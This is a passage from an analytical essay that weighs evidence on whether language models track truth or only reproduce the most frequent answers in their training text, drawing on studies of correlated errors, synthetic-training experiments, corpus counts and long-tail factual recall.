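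Zhang and colleagues tested this by training chess models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 raised the share of moves matching a strong chess program's first choice from 23% to 30%. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were too alike, and they found that stronger players chose less varied moves in common positions.

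After about 15 moves most chess positions are new, so the models were not literally counting votes from earlier games. They must have generalised from similar positions. The result still rules out one argument for truth-tracking, that a model more accurate than its sources must have some independent access to the truth. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about their own findings when they say that removing people's random errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond human experts.

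### When writers repeat each other's mistakes

Condorcet's theorem depends heavily on the voters being independent, and writers are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that votes can be correlated through common causes even if no voter influences another. Two journalists who have never met may both repeat an error from the same encyclopaedia. For a choice between two options, a more realistic version of the theorem allows the shared evidence to be misleading sometimes. A very large group is then right about as often as its evidence points the right way, so if the evidence misleads everyone on a tenth of the questions, a million voters will get that tenth wrong.

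A simple model of copying, in which voters sometimes adopt the view of an opinion leader, gives an idea of how little it takes. Return to the question with 50 wrong answers, and suppose that a reference work gives one of them. A fraction λ of passages copy the reference work, and the rest are right 10% of the time, as before. The copied mistake wins if

λ + 0.018(1 − λ) > 0.1(1 − λ),

which is true once λ exceeds about 7.6%. If this much copying happened on every question, the frequency-matcher would be exactly as accurate as the reference work, however many other passages there were.

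In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) measured how often the most common answer is correct in real data. They collected figures for 1,000 stocks from 55 websites and for 1,200 flights from 38, and checked samples against more authoritative figures. The most common value was correct for 90.8% of the stock data and 86.4% of the flight data, compared with 86% and 80% for the average website. Some individual websites were more accurate than the most common value.

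Copying accounted for much of the remaining error in the flight data. In one group of five websites with identical data, only 71% of the values were correct, and in a group of four, only 53%. When Li and colleagues kept one website from each group of copiers, the accuracy of the most common value rose from 86.4% to 92.7%. The stock figures are a slightly weaker test because their standard of correctness was a vote among five popular financial websites, while the standard for flights came from the airlines. The datasets don't resemble the text used to train a language model, but they show that matching frequencies alone can give about 90% accuracy on ordinary factual data.

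Language models also make correlated mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even across companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

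Agreement between models is therefore not much like agreement between independent witnesses. Nor do shared mistakes by themselves show that models match frequencies. Models that copied the same myths would err together, but so would models that tracked the truth, if they all lacked the same facts or if one wrong option was especially plausible. Errors in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share mistakes, because they would all give the true answer and be marked wrong.

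### Training models on contradictory answers

Unlike an ideal frequency-matcher, a real network might give right answers more probability than their share of the training text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, looked for this preference by training small models from scratch on text with a known number of right and wrong answers.

The training text consisted of 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, solving equations and differentiation. Each appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, a program made scattered mistakes by replacing a step with a plausible but incorrect one, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In another, the errors were coherent, meaning that one false rule produced all the mistakes in problems of the same type. For example, a(b + c) always became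 ab + c instead of ab + ac.

To test whether a model prefers correct solutions, researchers usually check whether it gives the correct solution more probability than one particular wrong solution. Krestnikov points out that a model that only matches frequencies can pass this test without having that preference. Suppose the model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which of 12 possible mistakes a wrong solution will contain. It gives 50% to the correct solution and splits the other 50% among the mistakes, about 4% each, so the correct solution wins every comparison.

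To remove the distortion, Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error-making program could have produced for a problem:

correct share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ)].

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure. If it has memorised the text, it gives half the probability to each of the two solutions it saw for the problem. If it can't predict the mistake, it spreads half over the possible mistakes and still gives the other half to the correct solution.

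The largest model in the main experiment had 86 million parameters. Trained on scattered mistakes, it had a correct share of 59.0%, and a second set of problems, with errors made by a different program, gave 59.4%. In the usual pairwise test, the same model favoured the correct solution on 87.4% of problems. That is 37.4 points above chance, while the correct share is only 9.0 points above it. A 59% share means that each correct solution counted for as much as 1.44 wrong ones, since 1.44/(1.44 + 1) = 0.59.

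Models with 3.5, 12 and 26 million parameters had correct shares of only 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1%. Small models give some probability to many wrong solutions that never appeared in their training text, and together these lower the correct share, so the low figures don't mean that small models prefer falsehoods. On a related set of problems with no mistakes in the training text, the smallest model's correct share was 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest. This effect could hide a small preference for correct solutions in the smaller models. On the second set of problems, the preference did appear in the models with 12 and 26 million parameters.

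With coherent errors, however, the models favoured the correct solution on between 43.5% and 48.8% of problems at the four sizes, so no model favoured the correct rule. The figures fell slightly below 50% mainly because the false rules tended to produce shorter solutions, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the figures were between 46.7% and 49.3%. In another test, the smallest model favoured the more common rule whether or not it was true. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model favoured the false solution on 72% of problems, and at 80% it did so on 90%.

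Krestnikov also trained the 86-million-parameter model on text with two or four different scattered mistakes for each correct solution. A model that only matched frequencies would then be correct one third or one fifth of the time.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Frequency-matcher's correct share | Measured correct share | Measured, equal lengths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
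| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

The first row is a little lower than the 59.0% in the main experiment because these runs included problems that the main experiment left out. The gap between the measured share and the frequency-matcher's share grows as mistakes become more common, but Krestnikov concludes only that the preference doesn't shrink.

The models also wrote solutions to 500 new problems, using greedy decoding. At 86 million parameters, the model trained on scattered mistakes solved 52.8% and the one trained on coherent errors solved 35.5%. At 12 million, the figures were 46.7% and 31.7%, although the correct share at that size gave no sign of a preference. Greedy decoding alone can produce such a gap, because scattered mistakes split the half of the probability that goes to wrong answers among many of them, which leaves the correct answer as the most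 likely one. So a 15-point difference in accuracy between two models doesn't by itself show that either prefers the truth.

### What makes a falsehood easy to reject

Krestnikov originally attributed the preference to compression. Training rewards a model for predicting text in as few bits as possible. A correct rule is short and covers every problem, whereas a model has to memorise scattered mistakes one by one, so training might lead it to favour the correct rule. If this were right, more complicated systems of false answers should be easier to reject. Krestnikov built two experiments to test this prediction but later withdrew both as evidence for the compression explanation.

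In one experiment, the wrong solution to each problem followed a false rule drawn at random from a set of up to ten. Adding rules to the set only divided the false probability among more answers. The correct share was 47.9% with one false rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. Pairwise accuracy still rose from 47% to 79% and then 90%, which seemed to support the compression hypothesis strongly.

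The other withdrawn experiment used a single false rule of adjustable complexity. The rule added an error to a product, taking the size of the error from a stored table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. Between one entry and 64, the correct solution's share of the probability rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when compared with only the wrong solution in the training text, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when compared with every wrong solution the table could have produced. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over many entries, so the first comparison leaves out the probability it gives to the other wrong solutions.

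The version with one table entry is an exception to the finding about coherent errors. It uses a single, perfectly consistent false rule, yet the correct share was above 50% at all four model sizes. Krestnikov notes that this rule makes only the first multiplication in a solution wrong, but has no tested explanation for the difference.

A later experiment varied how hard it was for a model to learn which mistake to expect. It used larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on new problems. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten errors the false solution contained. Other versions used the sum of two or three last digits. In the hardest version, the mistake depended on all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned this rule. Krestnikov measured the correct share against the same set of possible mistakes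 each time.

Across the model sizes, the correct share was between 54.5% and 56.8% when the mistakes were random, and between 53.2% and 56.1% when they followed the pattern that no model learned. It was between 43.1% and 44.7% with the pattern based on one digit, and just below 50% with the patterns based on two or three digits. Correct solutions therefore lost their advantage when a model could learn to predict the mistakes, even though the mistakes were just as false and just as common.

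It is less clear that the models came to favour the false pattern. In the model with 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had 65.1% of the probability when compared with only the mistake that the one-digit pattern picked out. The correct share could have fallen below 50% because the models shifted probability from the correct solution to other mistakes. The problems also differed between the random and one-digit versions, so the models may not have learned the arithmetic equally well.

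Krestnikov made a similar comparison on 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. When a program replaced names consistently, for instance turning every "France" into "Japan", models favoured the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs, about what a frequency-matcher would do. With random replacements they favoured it in about 70% of pairs, but this shows little, because there are so many possible replacements that a frequency-matcher would favour the true paragraph almost every time. Adding up the alternatives doesn't solve this problem. Paragraphs with one name to replace had about 2,800 alternatives, and even a model trained only on the true text gave the true version just 5.6% of the total.

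False rules may be easier to reject when they conflict with other things in the text. In one variant, Krestnikov added checks that linked the false solutions to other kinds of problem. Models then favoured correct solutions in 60% to 71% of pairs, compared with about half without the checks. This is only suggestive, because Krestnikov measured it with the pairwise test rather than the correct share. But it matters for real falsehoods because many of them conflict with other things people write, while Krestnikov's main false rules had no such conflicts.

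The experiments suggest that models modestly prefer correct answers beyond what frequency explains, but not over most consistent falsehoods. It is doubtful that even this modest preference is for truth, because the correct solutions followed rules that a model could learn, and they had an advantage only over mistakes that it couldn't predict. Many true answers don't follow from any rule. A person's name and career don't determine their birthday, for example, so there is no obvious reason why a model could predict the right date more easily than a wrong one.

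The models were also very different from current chatbots. The largest had 3.08 billion parameters and was trained only on synthetic mathematics, for less than one full pass through the text. None of the models went through post-training. The network's design may matter too. When the mistakes were random, a 413-million-parameter model with an older design, similar to GPT-2, had a correct share of only 51.2%, while a newer design of almost the same size had 56.8%. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

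Even if the same preference carried over to chatbots, it would seldom change a greedy frequency-matcher's score, because the most common answer is already right where mistakes scatter and there is plenty of text. If each right passage counted as much as 1.44 wrong ones, sampling on the question with 50 wrong answers would be right 13.8% of the time instead of 10%, but the greedy answer would be the same. The preference could change the greedy answer where a question has few relevant passages or two answers are nearly tied. Extra weight for the truth would make the most difference where a single consistent falsehood is the most common answer, as may be true of some popular misconceptions, but Krestnikov's models mostly showed no preference for the truth when the falsehood was consistent.

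## Which observations would tell the two hypotheses apart?

On most quiz questions, the true answer is also the one that most writers give, so truth-tracking and frequency-matching both predict it. To tell the two hypotheses apart, a researcher needs questions on which they predict different answers. To find such questions, the researcher must know whether more passages in the training text give a particular false answer than give the true one.

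### Four kinds of question

Those two facts sort questions into four cells. The true answer counts as common if a model had many chances to learn it, and rare otherwise. Any cut-off is a little arbitrary. In *LMEnt*, for example, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) count a fact as frequent when the two things it connects, such as a country and its capital, occur together in at least 100 chunks of the training text.

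The table gives invented passage counts for one question in each cell and shows what each version of the two hypotheses predicts. The predictions in the live-tracking column assume that the model can access a correct record and uses it.

| Question | Copies shares (temperature 1) | Gives the most common answer | Follows associations | Inherited tracking | Live tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
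| Truth common, no falsehood commoner (900 true, 100 false) | Right 90% of the time | Right | Usually right | Right | Right |
| Truth common, one falsehood commoner (400 true, 600 false) | Right 40% of the time | Wrong | Wrong if the falsehood is a stock phrase | Right if the better-checked passages give the truth | Right |
| Truth rare, no falsehood commoner (3 true, 2 with different mistakes) | Right 60% of the time | Right if it retains the 3 passages | Right only if the true answer is typical of its kind | Right if it retains the 3 passages | Right |
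| Truth rare, one falsehood commoner (2 true, 8 false) | Right 20% of the time | Wrong | Usually wrong | Right if it retains and favours the 2 passages, or can infer the answer | Right |

The two hypotheses can be told apart on questions where a falsehood appears more often than the truth in the training text, and these questions work best when the truth is common too. If the truth appears 400 times, the model has had the chance to learn it, so repeating the falsehood counts against tracking. A true answer counts against the version of frequency-matching that critics mostly need, in which the model gives the most common answer. When the truth is rare, a false answer is much weaker evidence against tracking, because a model that tracks truth through text can't reproduce an answer that barely appears there.

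A drop in accuracy on rare truths without a popular rival suggests that a model depends on its training text, but it doesn't distinguish a frequency-matcher from an inherited tracker. Both should do worse on people who appear in fewer passages, whereas a model that can look up birth records should do as well on obscure people as on famous ones.

A model that copies shares is harder to detect with one answer per question. In the second row, the share-copying model gives the truth 40% of the time, but so would a model that tracked the truth on 40% of such questions and repeated the falsehood on the rest. Asking each question ten times would distinguish them. The share-copying model would give ten identical answers only about 0.6% of the time (0.4¹⁰ + 0.6¹⁰), while the other model would nearly always give the same answer all ten times.

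Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, came close to this design. They showed models some labelled claims that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that labels claims by how plausible they sound should do badly on this test. Scores rose and fell sharply during training. But a claim can sound false without being rare. Trivia pages may well state the fact about Mercury far more often than anyone denies it, in which case a model that follows frequency would also get it right. To tell the two hypotheses apart, someone would have to count how often each claim is stated and denied in the training data.

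### What ten questions can show

Suppose that on questions about popular falsehoods a truth-tracker is right 70% of the time and a frequency-matcher 5% of the time. A model answers ten of them and gets six right. If the questions are independent, the likelihood ratio is

(0.70/0.05)⁶ × (0.30/0.95)⁴ ≈ 75,000.

Each right answer multiplies the ratio by 14, and each wrong one divides it by about 3.2. Four right answers out of ten would still favour truth-tracking by 38 to 1. Three would be nearly neutral, and two would favour frequency-matching by about 52 to 1.

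If the model answers a thousand questions on which both hypotheses predict 95% accuracy, every factor in the calculation is 0.95/0.95 or 0.05/0.05, so the ratio is 1 whatever the model scores. Even if truth-tracking predicted 96% and the model got 960 right, the thousand questions would favour truth-tracking by only about 3 to 1, which is weaker evidence than a single right answer to a diagnostic question.

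These comparisons use the philosopher Ian Hacking's law of likelihood, which says that data support one hypothesis over another whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 1. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) recounts that Hacking later doubted whether a ratio of a given size means the same strength of evidence in every application. Some statisticians and philosophers, called likelihoodists, rely on such ratios alone, but only where the likelihoods are completely objective, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*. The 70% and 5% used here are not objective, so the figure of 75,000 can't be taken at face value.

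If the ten questions were five questions in two wordings each, and the model always answered both wordings alike, six right answers would count as only three independent ones, and the ratio would fall to about 270. An error in the 5% figure would lower the ratio more. If the researcher misjudged which answer is more common on 28% of the questions, and a frequency-matcher gets 95% of those right, its expected score would be about 30%. Six right answers out of ten would then favour truth-tracking by only about 5 to 1.

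Besides checking whether models repeat popular falsehoods, researchers can train models on texts that differ only in how often they state the truth, and see whether the answers follow the majority. They can pose problems whose answers nobody has written down, so that a model that only matches frequency has no answer to copy. They can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as truth from a model's internal activations, and see whether it separates true statements from equally common false ones. They can also measure a model's confidence when it repeats a popular falsehood, which should be high if the model follows frequency and lower if it has picked up reasons for doubt.

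### Counting what the training text says

Sorting questions into cells requires access to the training text, which is often proprietary (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). Researchers who study closed models have to use a public corpus or a proxy, such as a Wikipedia page's view count. A few developers, including those of Olmo and Apertus, publish everything.

Counting phrases in an open model's training text has become quick. A search program called infini-gram sorts every position in a corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so the program only has to find the first and the last to count them. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a compressed index for 46 terabytes of text. The index is 44% of the text's size and returns counts for short phrases within 0.4 seconds. OLMoTrace takes about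 4.5 seconds to search a model's whole answer for long stretches that appear word for word in the 4.6 trillion tokens of training text. *The COUNT* (2026) provides precomputed counts of word sequences for Olmo 3's full pretraining corpus.

Researchers can use such counts to measure frequency-matching directly. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares the probability a model gives each word with how often that word follows the preceding ones in the model's own training text. However, the comparison uses sequences of at most five words, which are seldom long enough to identify a fact.

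Counting phrases also misses claims that are worded differently. A passage about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "Buffalo", "The Bills" or just "the team". Gottesman and colleagues used software to label mentions of people, places and things in English Wikipedia with unique identifiers, including indirect mentions like "the team". Searching by identifier found more correct mentions than searching by name for 66% to 80% of the entities they tested, depending on the kind of name search. Adding nicknames to the name search made it worse, and in one version only 27% of the passages found were about the right entity. Labelling 3.6 billion tokens took eight graphics processors five days. At that rate, the same hardware would need about 17 years to label 4.6 trillion.

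*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that finds exact matches for a phrase as well as versions in which similar words replace the original ones or a word is missing. It usually searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. It can't match "U.S." with "United States" because it compares single words with single words.

A more serious problem is that a passage can mention a claim in order to deny it. Suppose that 300 passages state a myth and another 500 mention it only to correct it. A search finds the myth in 800 passages and the truth in 500, so the researcher concludes that the myth is more common. But only 300 passages support the myth, while 500 support the truth, so a frequency-matcher could give the true answer and be mistaken for a truth-tracker. Finding the text that supports an answer is difficult even in a small collection. Li, Banburski-Fahey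 and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested this on 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles. Their best method put the supporting article among its first ten results 52% of the time on average, compared with 37% for the best standard search method.

Post-training complicates the count further. It contributed 1.6 billion of the 4.6 trillion tokens behind the Olmo model that Liu and colleagues describe, or less than 0.04%. Those texts would barely affect a plain count, yet they can change which answers a model favours. Testing the base model as well helps. If the model starts to favour the true answer over the false one only after post-training, pretraining counts can't explain the change, and a critic would have to look to the fine-tuning examples and the rewards. Even a perfect count wouldn't show that particular passages caused an answer. Liu and colleagues give the same warning about the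 matches that OLMoTrace finds.

### Leaked questions and unreliable answer keys

Test questions often appear in the training text. Xu and colleagues treated a question as leaked if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches occurred in a corpus. By that standard, 27.7% of a sample from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, had leaked into one large web corpus. Across all the tests they examined, 83% of the questions leaked into that corpus appeared there with the correct answer.

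Leaks can spoil questions about popular falsehoods in particular. If a website reproduces a quiz about myths along with its answers, the myth may still be more common in the training text as a whole, but the true answer will be more common in text that contains the exact question. A frequency-matcher that goes by the exact wording will then give the true answer. Rewording the question is a partial check for this.

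Filters catch the obvious cases of test questions appearing in training data. *Olmo 3* describes a program that looks mainly for matching questions and uses matching answers and passages as supporting evidence when a question is short or edited. Using soft search, which allows inexact matches, Yoneda and colleagues found a copy of a test problem about two numbers with a given sum and difference in one corpus. Only the numbers had been changed, and the solution came right after it. Among 2,564 test questions, exact matching flagged 338, and soft search added 36, of which 29 were genuine.

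*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle test word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed this error. The paper also found training items that pose the same programming problem as a test question in different words, and no single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

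The answer key may also be wrong. Gottesman and colleagues note that researchers commonly build tests of knowledge from Wikipedia, which many other websites copy. An error in Wikipedia can therefore make both the official answer and the most common answer wrong. On a test of 100 questions with five such errors, a model that always gave the true answer would score 95, while one that repeated the consensus could score 100. A list of popular falsehoods has a different problem because it includes only those that somebody has already exposed. A written correction usually exists for each, so a model could get a perfect score by inherited tracking alone.

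### Redefining frequency-matching after the result

If the questions pass all these checks and a model still gets six out of ten right, a critic may reply that the model matches frequencies, but only those in reliable sources. Some evidence supports this. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) found that a model learned more from new statements if they carried a label that had previously marked reliable ones.

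The critic is now proposing a weighted count. If nₛ(a) is the number of passages in source s that give the answer a, and wₛ is the weight of that source, the model gives whichever answer has the highest

score(a) = Σ wₛ · nₛ(a).

Ordinary frequency-matching makes all the weights equal. Whether the new version is still a rival to truth-tracking depends on where the weights come from.

A critic could fix the weights of passages in advance by some feature other than truth, such as formal style. Suppose that 90 casual passages state a myth and 10 formal ones correct it. If each formal passage counts as much as 12 casual ones, the correction outweighs the myth by 120 to 90. Using the same weight, the critic must predict that the myth would outweigh only five formal corrections by 90 to 60, and that ten formal passages stating a falsehood would outweigh 90 casual ones stating the truth. These predictions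 could easily fail, so this version of the critic's hypothesis is a genuine rival.

If the weights instead follow how often each source is right because its writers check the facts, the critic has described inherited tracking. The result from Krasheninnikov and colleagues doesn't establish this, because their experiment counted a source as reliable if it agreed with the other training text. Well-coordinated propaganda could get a high weight in the same way. Repetition may also override the weights. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) reports that in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), repeating a claim could reverse the preference for credible sources across 13 models.

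A critic who chooses the weights separately for each question can explain any answer that appears in the training text by giving its source a large enough weight. This version of the hypothesis would fit whether the model repeated the myth or gave the true answer, so no test could count against it.

For problems that nobody has answered in writing, the critic may appeal to how often the reasoning steps appear in the training text. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the documents that most influenced a model's solutions to simple mathematical problems often demonstrated the method but almost never contained the answer. Whether this helps the critic depends on which steps count as common. Wen and colleagues used many variants of a well-known puzzle, similar to this one: a bat and a ball cost $2.30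 together, and the bat costs $1.90 more than the ball. The tempting step is to subtract $1.90 from $2.30, which makes the ball 40 cents. The right answer is 20 cents, since the bat then costs $2.10.

The critic might mean that the model takes the step that most often follows such words, whether or not that step is valid. If the critic can show that this step is subtraction, this version predicts an answer of 40 cents, and an answer of 20 cents would refute it. The critic might instead mean that the model takes whichever steps are valid for the numbers given. That version predicts 20 cents, but it is no longer an alternative to the hypothesis that the model tracks truth.

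A critic can shift the likelihood ratio in their favour by redefining their hypothesis after seeing the score. A truth-tracker that is right 70% of the time has a 20% probability of getting exactly six out of ten. If the critic then decides that frequency-matching means being right 60% of the time, that hypothesis gives the score a probability of 25%, and the result slightly favours the critic. If the critic had said beforehand only that every score from 0 to 10 was equally likely, the probability would have been 9%, and the result would favour truth-tracking by 2.2 to 1. *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), a blog post on statistical evidence, objects to the law of likelihood because anyone who looks for a rival hypothesis that fits the data will easily find one.

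It can be reasonable to change a theory after a bad result. According to Allan's *Imre Lakatos*, the philosopher of science Lakatos held that one has to know a theory's history to judge whether it is scientific. He objected to changes that rescue a theory by making it rule out less than before. By that standard, a critic may adopt the 60% version as long as it also makes a definite prediction about ten new questions.

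Defenders of truth-tracking can also explain away unfavorable results. When a model repeats a myth, they can say that it has the right answer but failed to produce it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, accept that a system may have an ability that it doesn't always display, much as people make mistakes when their memory or attention lapses. But they add that such explanations are ad hoc without independent support. A defender could provide some by predicting, before the test, which wordings of the question will lead the model to repeat the myth and which will lead it to answer correctly.

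## Do models fail when the right answer is rare in training text?

Language models are less accurate when fewer training documents contain the answer. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this in models with public training text. They used software to label mentions of people, places and things, then counted the documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, for example, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

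The counts are rough, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace. When Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions, a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Ten matching documents might include only three or four that give the answer. Counts of the subject or answer alone were worse predictors of accuracy, and were unrelated to it among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

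Questions about rare facts might also be harder for some other reason. To check this, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time after deleting every matching document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents, but only a little on questions that had few, because the first model already did badly on those. The deletions removed about 30% of the training text but made the second model only slightly worse in general.

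### Why failing on rare facts is weak evidence

Deleting documents about Dante's birthplace doesn't change the fact that he was born in Florence, but a model trained without them is less likely to give that answer. The experiment therefore shows that the model gets such facts from its training text. The result counts against live tracking, but inherited tracking and frequency-matching both predict it. People also forget things they have read only once, and this doesn't show that they merely repeat what they have read most often.

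A model that always gave the most common answer in its training text would still get a rare fact right if no single wrong answer were more common. A model that fails on such a question has either not retained the relevant passages or can't use them.

Training text often contains answers that a model can't give reliably. Earlier researchers had classed a question as unanswerable for a model unless the model got it right every time. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, tested this rule on Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model with public training text. They found that the training text contained the answers to 94.7% of the questions classed as unanswerable. They used another language model to judge whether a document contained the answer, and it agreed with human annotators 82.8% of the time.

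Models can use evidence they are given. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia passage containing each answer, accuracy rose most on the rare facts and became higher for them than for common ones. Human annotators who could read the Wikipedia pages were also more accurate on rare facts, perhaps because questions about obscure subjects are simpler and the articles are shorter. This suggests that questions about rare facts aren't harder in themselves, though it doesn't show that people remember rare facts better than models do.

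A wrong guess isn't very informative either. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of basketball players were born in one large city and 0.1% in a particular small town. Before considering anything about a particular player, the city is 50 times as likely as the town. If a faint trace of one article favours the town by 20 to 1, the odds become

50 × 1/20 = 2.5 to 1 in favour of the city.

Someone who cared only about answering correctly would name the city, and so would a model that simply favoured common answers. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about the physicist Enrico Fermi. If a model's training text doesn't say where he was born, guessing Rome from his Italian name is reasonable.

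### Have newer models overcome the problem?

Early results suggested that larger models would not help much with rare facts. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) used the popularity of a question's subject to estimate how often it appeared in training text. They found that increasing model size mainly improved recall of popular facts and barely improved recall of obscure ones. Kandpal and colleagues found steady but slow improvement on rare facts. By their extrapolation, a model like BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who could read the source text.

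Newer models have done much better than this forecast suggested. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models without search on 1,094 questions drawn from web documents that a standard quality filter would remove from training text. Reliable sources support two different answers to each question, such as 26 and 27 August 1910 for Mother Teresa's date of birth. Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, the three models that most often gave both answers, gave a wrong answer or neither accepted answer on only 2% to 3% of the questions. In the Qwen3.5 family, this failure rate fell from 81% with 2 billion parameters to 8.5% with 397 billion.

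These figures don't mean the best models know almost every rare fact. A question is easier when it has two acceptable answers, and some questions are about very famous people, including Marilyn Monroe and Frederick Douglass.

Frequency still made a difference. Pan and colleagues counted how many documents in a public web corpus supported each answer, since most developers don't disclose their training text. They then fitted the equation

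Y = α + β₁ · z₁ + β₂ · z₂ + error,

where Y is the proportion of models with a given result on a question, and z₁ and z₂ are the logarithms of the document counts for the more common and less common answers, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. An increase of 1 in z₁ went with a fall of 10.2 percentage points in the failure rate. An increase of 1 in z₂ barely changed the failure rate, but it went with a rise of 15.1 points in the proportion of models that gave both answers.

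Even the best model gave both answers on only 52% of the questions, and models tended to omit the less common one. A model that only matched how often each answer appeared in its training text would do this, but so might a careful historian who had read many sources for one date and few for the other. Reliable sources support both answers, so these questions don't test whether a model picks a true answer over a false one.

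Search reduces a model's dependence on what it retained from training. When Kandpal and colleagues added three passages from a simple search program to each question, accuracy improved at every frequency, especially on rare facts, even though the program was slightly worse at finding passages about them. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, a smaller model with a search tool did substantially better on short factual questions than a larger model. These results fit the prediction that live access to records helps most with obscure subjects, though they reflect the model and the search tool together.

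### Rare numbers and improbable sentences

Forgetting is a less obvious explanation for a model's errors when it can derive the answer from a rule. Someone who knows how to multiply can work out 67 × 12 without having seen it before. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested three models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters on addition, multiplication and other numerical tasks, and counted how often the numbers appeared in the models' training text. In some versions they replaced the arithmetic sign with "#", so the models had to infer the operation. Elazar and colleagues summarise the result as a strong correlation between models' ability to solve simple problems and how often the numbers in those problems appeared in the training text.

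A system that always applied the rules of arithmetic correctly would not show this pattern. But common numbers also tend to be small or round, which could also explain the correlation. Most people who know how to multiply still find 60 × 12 easier than 67 × 12.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the correct output instead. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden text was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. The decoding rule was the same in both cases, so the probability of the output affected the answers. But the 13% is hard to explain by frequency alone, because a model that only produced common sentences would almost never produce the right improbable one. GPT-4 seems to have applied the rule unreliably and tended towards familiar text when it made mistakes.

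*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports a related effect in judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models were right more often when a frequency pattern pointed to the correct answer than when the pattern was weak or pointed the other way. Fine-tuning on such tasks strengthened the effect.

### When a common association displaces the truth

A more revealing test uses questions whose subject appears more often with a wrong answer than with the right one in the training text. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and smaller models trained on the same public text. For each fact, they counted the documents that contained both the subject and each possible answer.

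They first tried answering the questions from the counts alone. For each subject, a program took the words that were correct answers to some question of the same type and chose the one that appeared in the most documents with the subject. It got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J. The program ignores what the documents say about the subject, so a 60% score on this test is poor evidence that a model uses that information.

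GPT-J made some errors that the program would also make. For instance, it named Google as the owner of Bell Labs, which Nokia owns. Bell Labs appeared with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744. The right answer was not rare, so a lack of evidence is a poor explanation for this error.

But the error fits only some versions of frequency-matching. It fits the loosest version, in which a model follows word associations. A model that copied the most common answer to the question of who owns Bell Labs would probably not have answered Google, since probably few of the 5,167 documents that mention both companies state that one owns the other.

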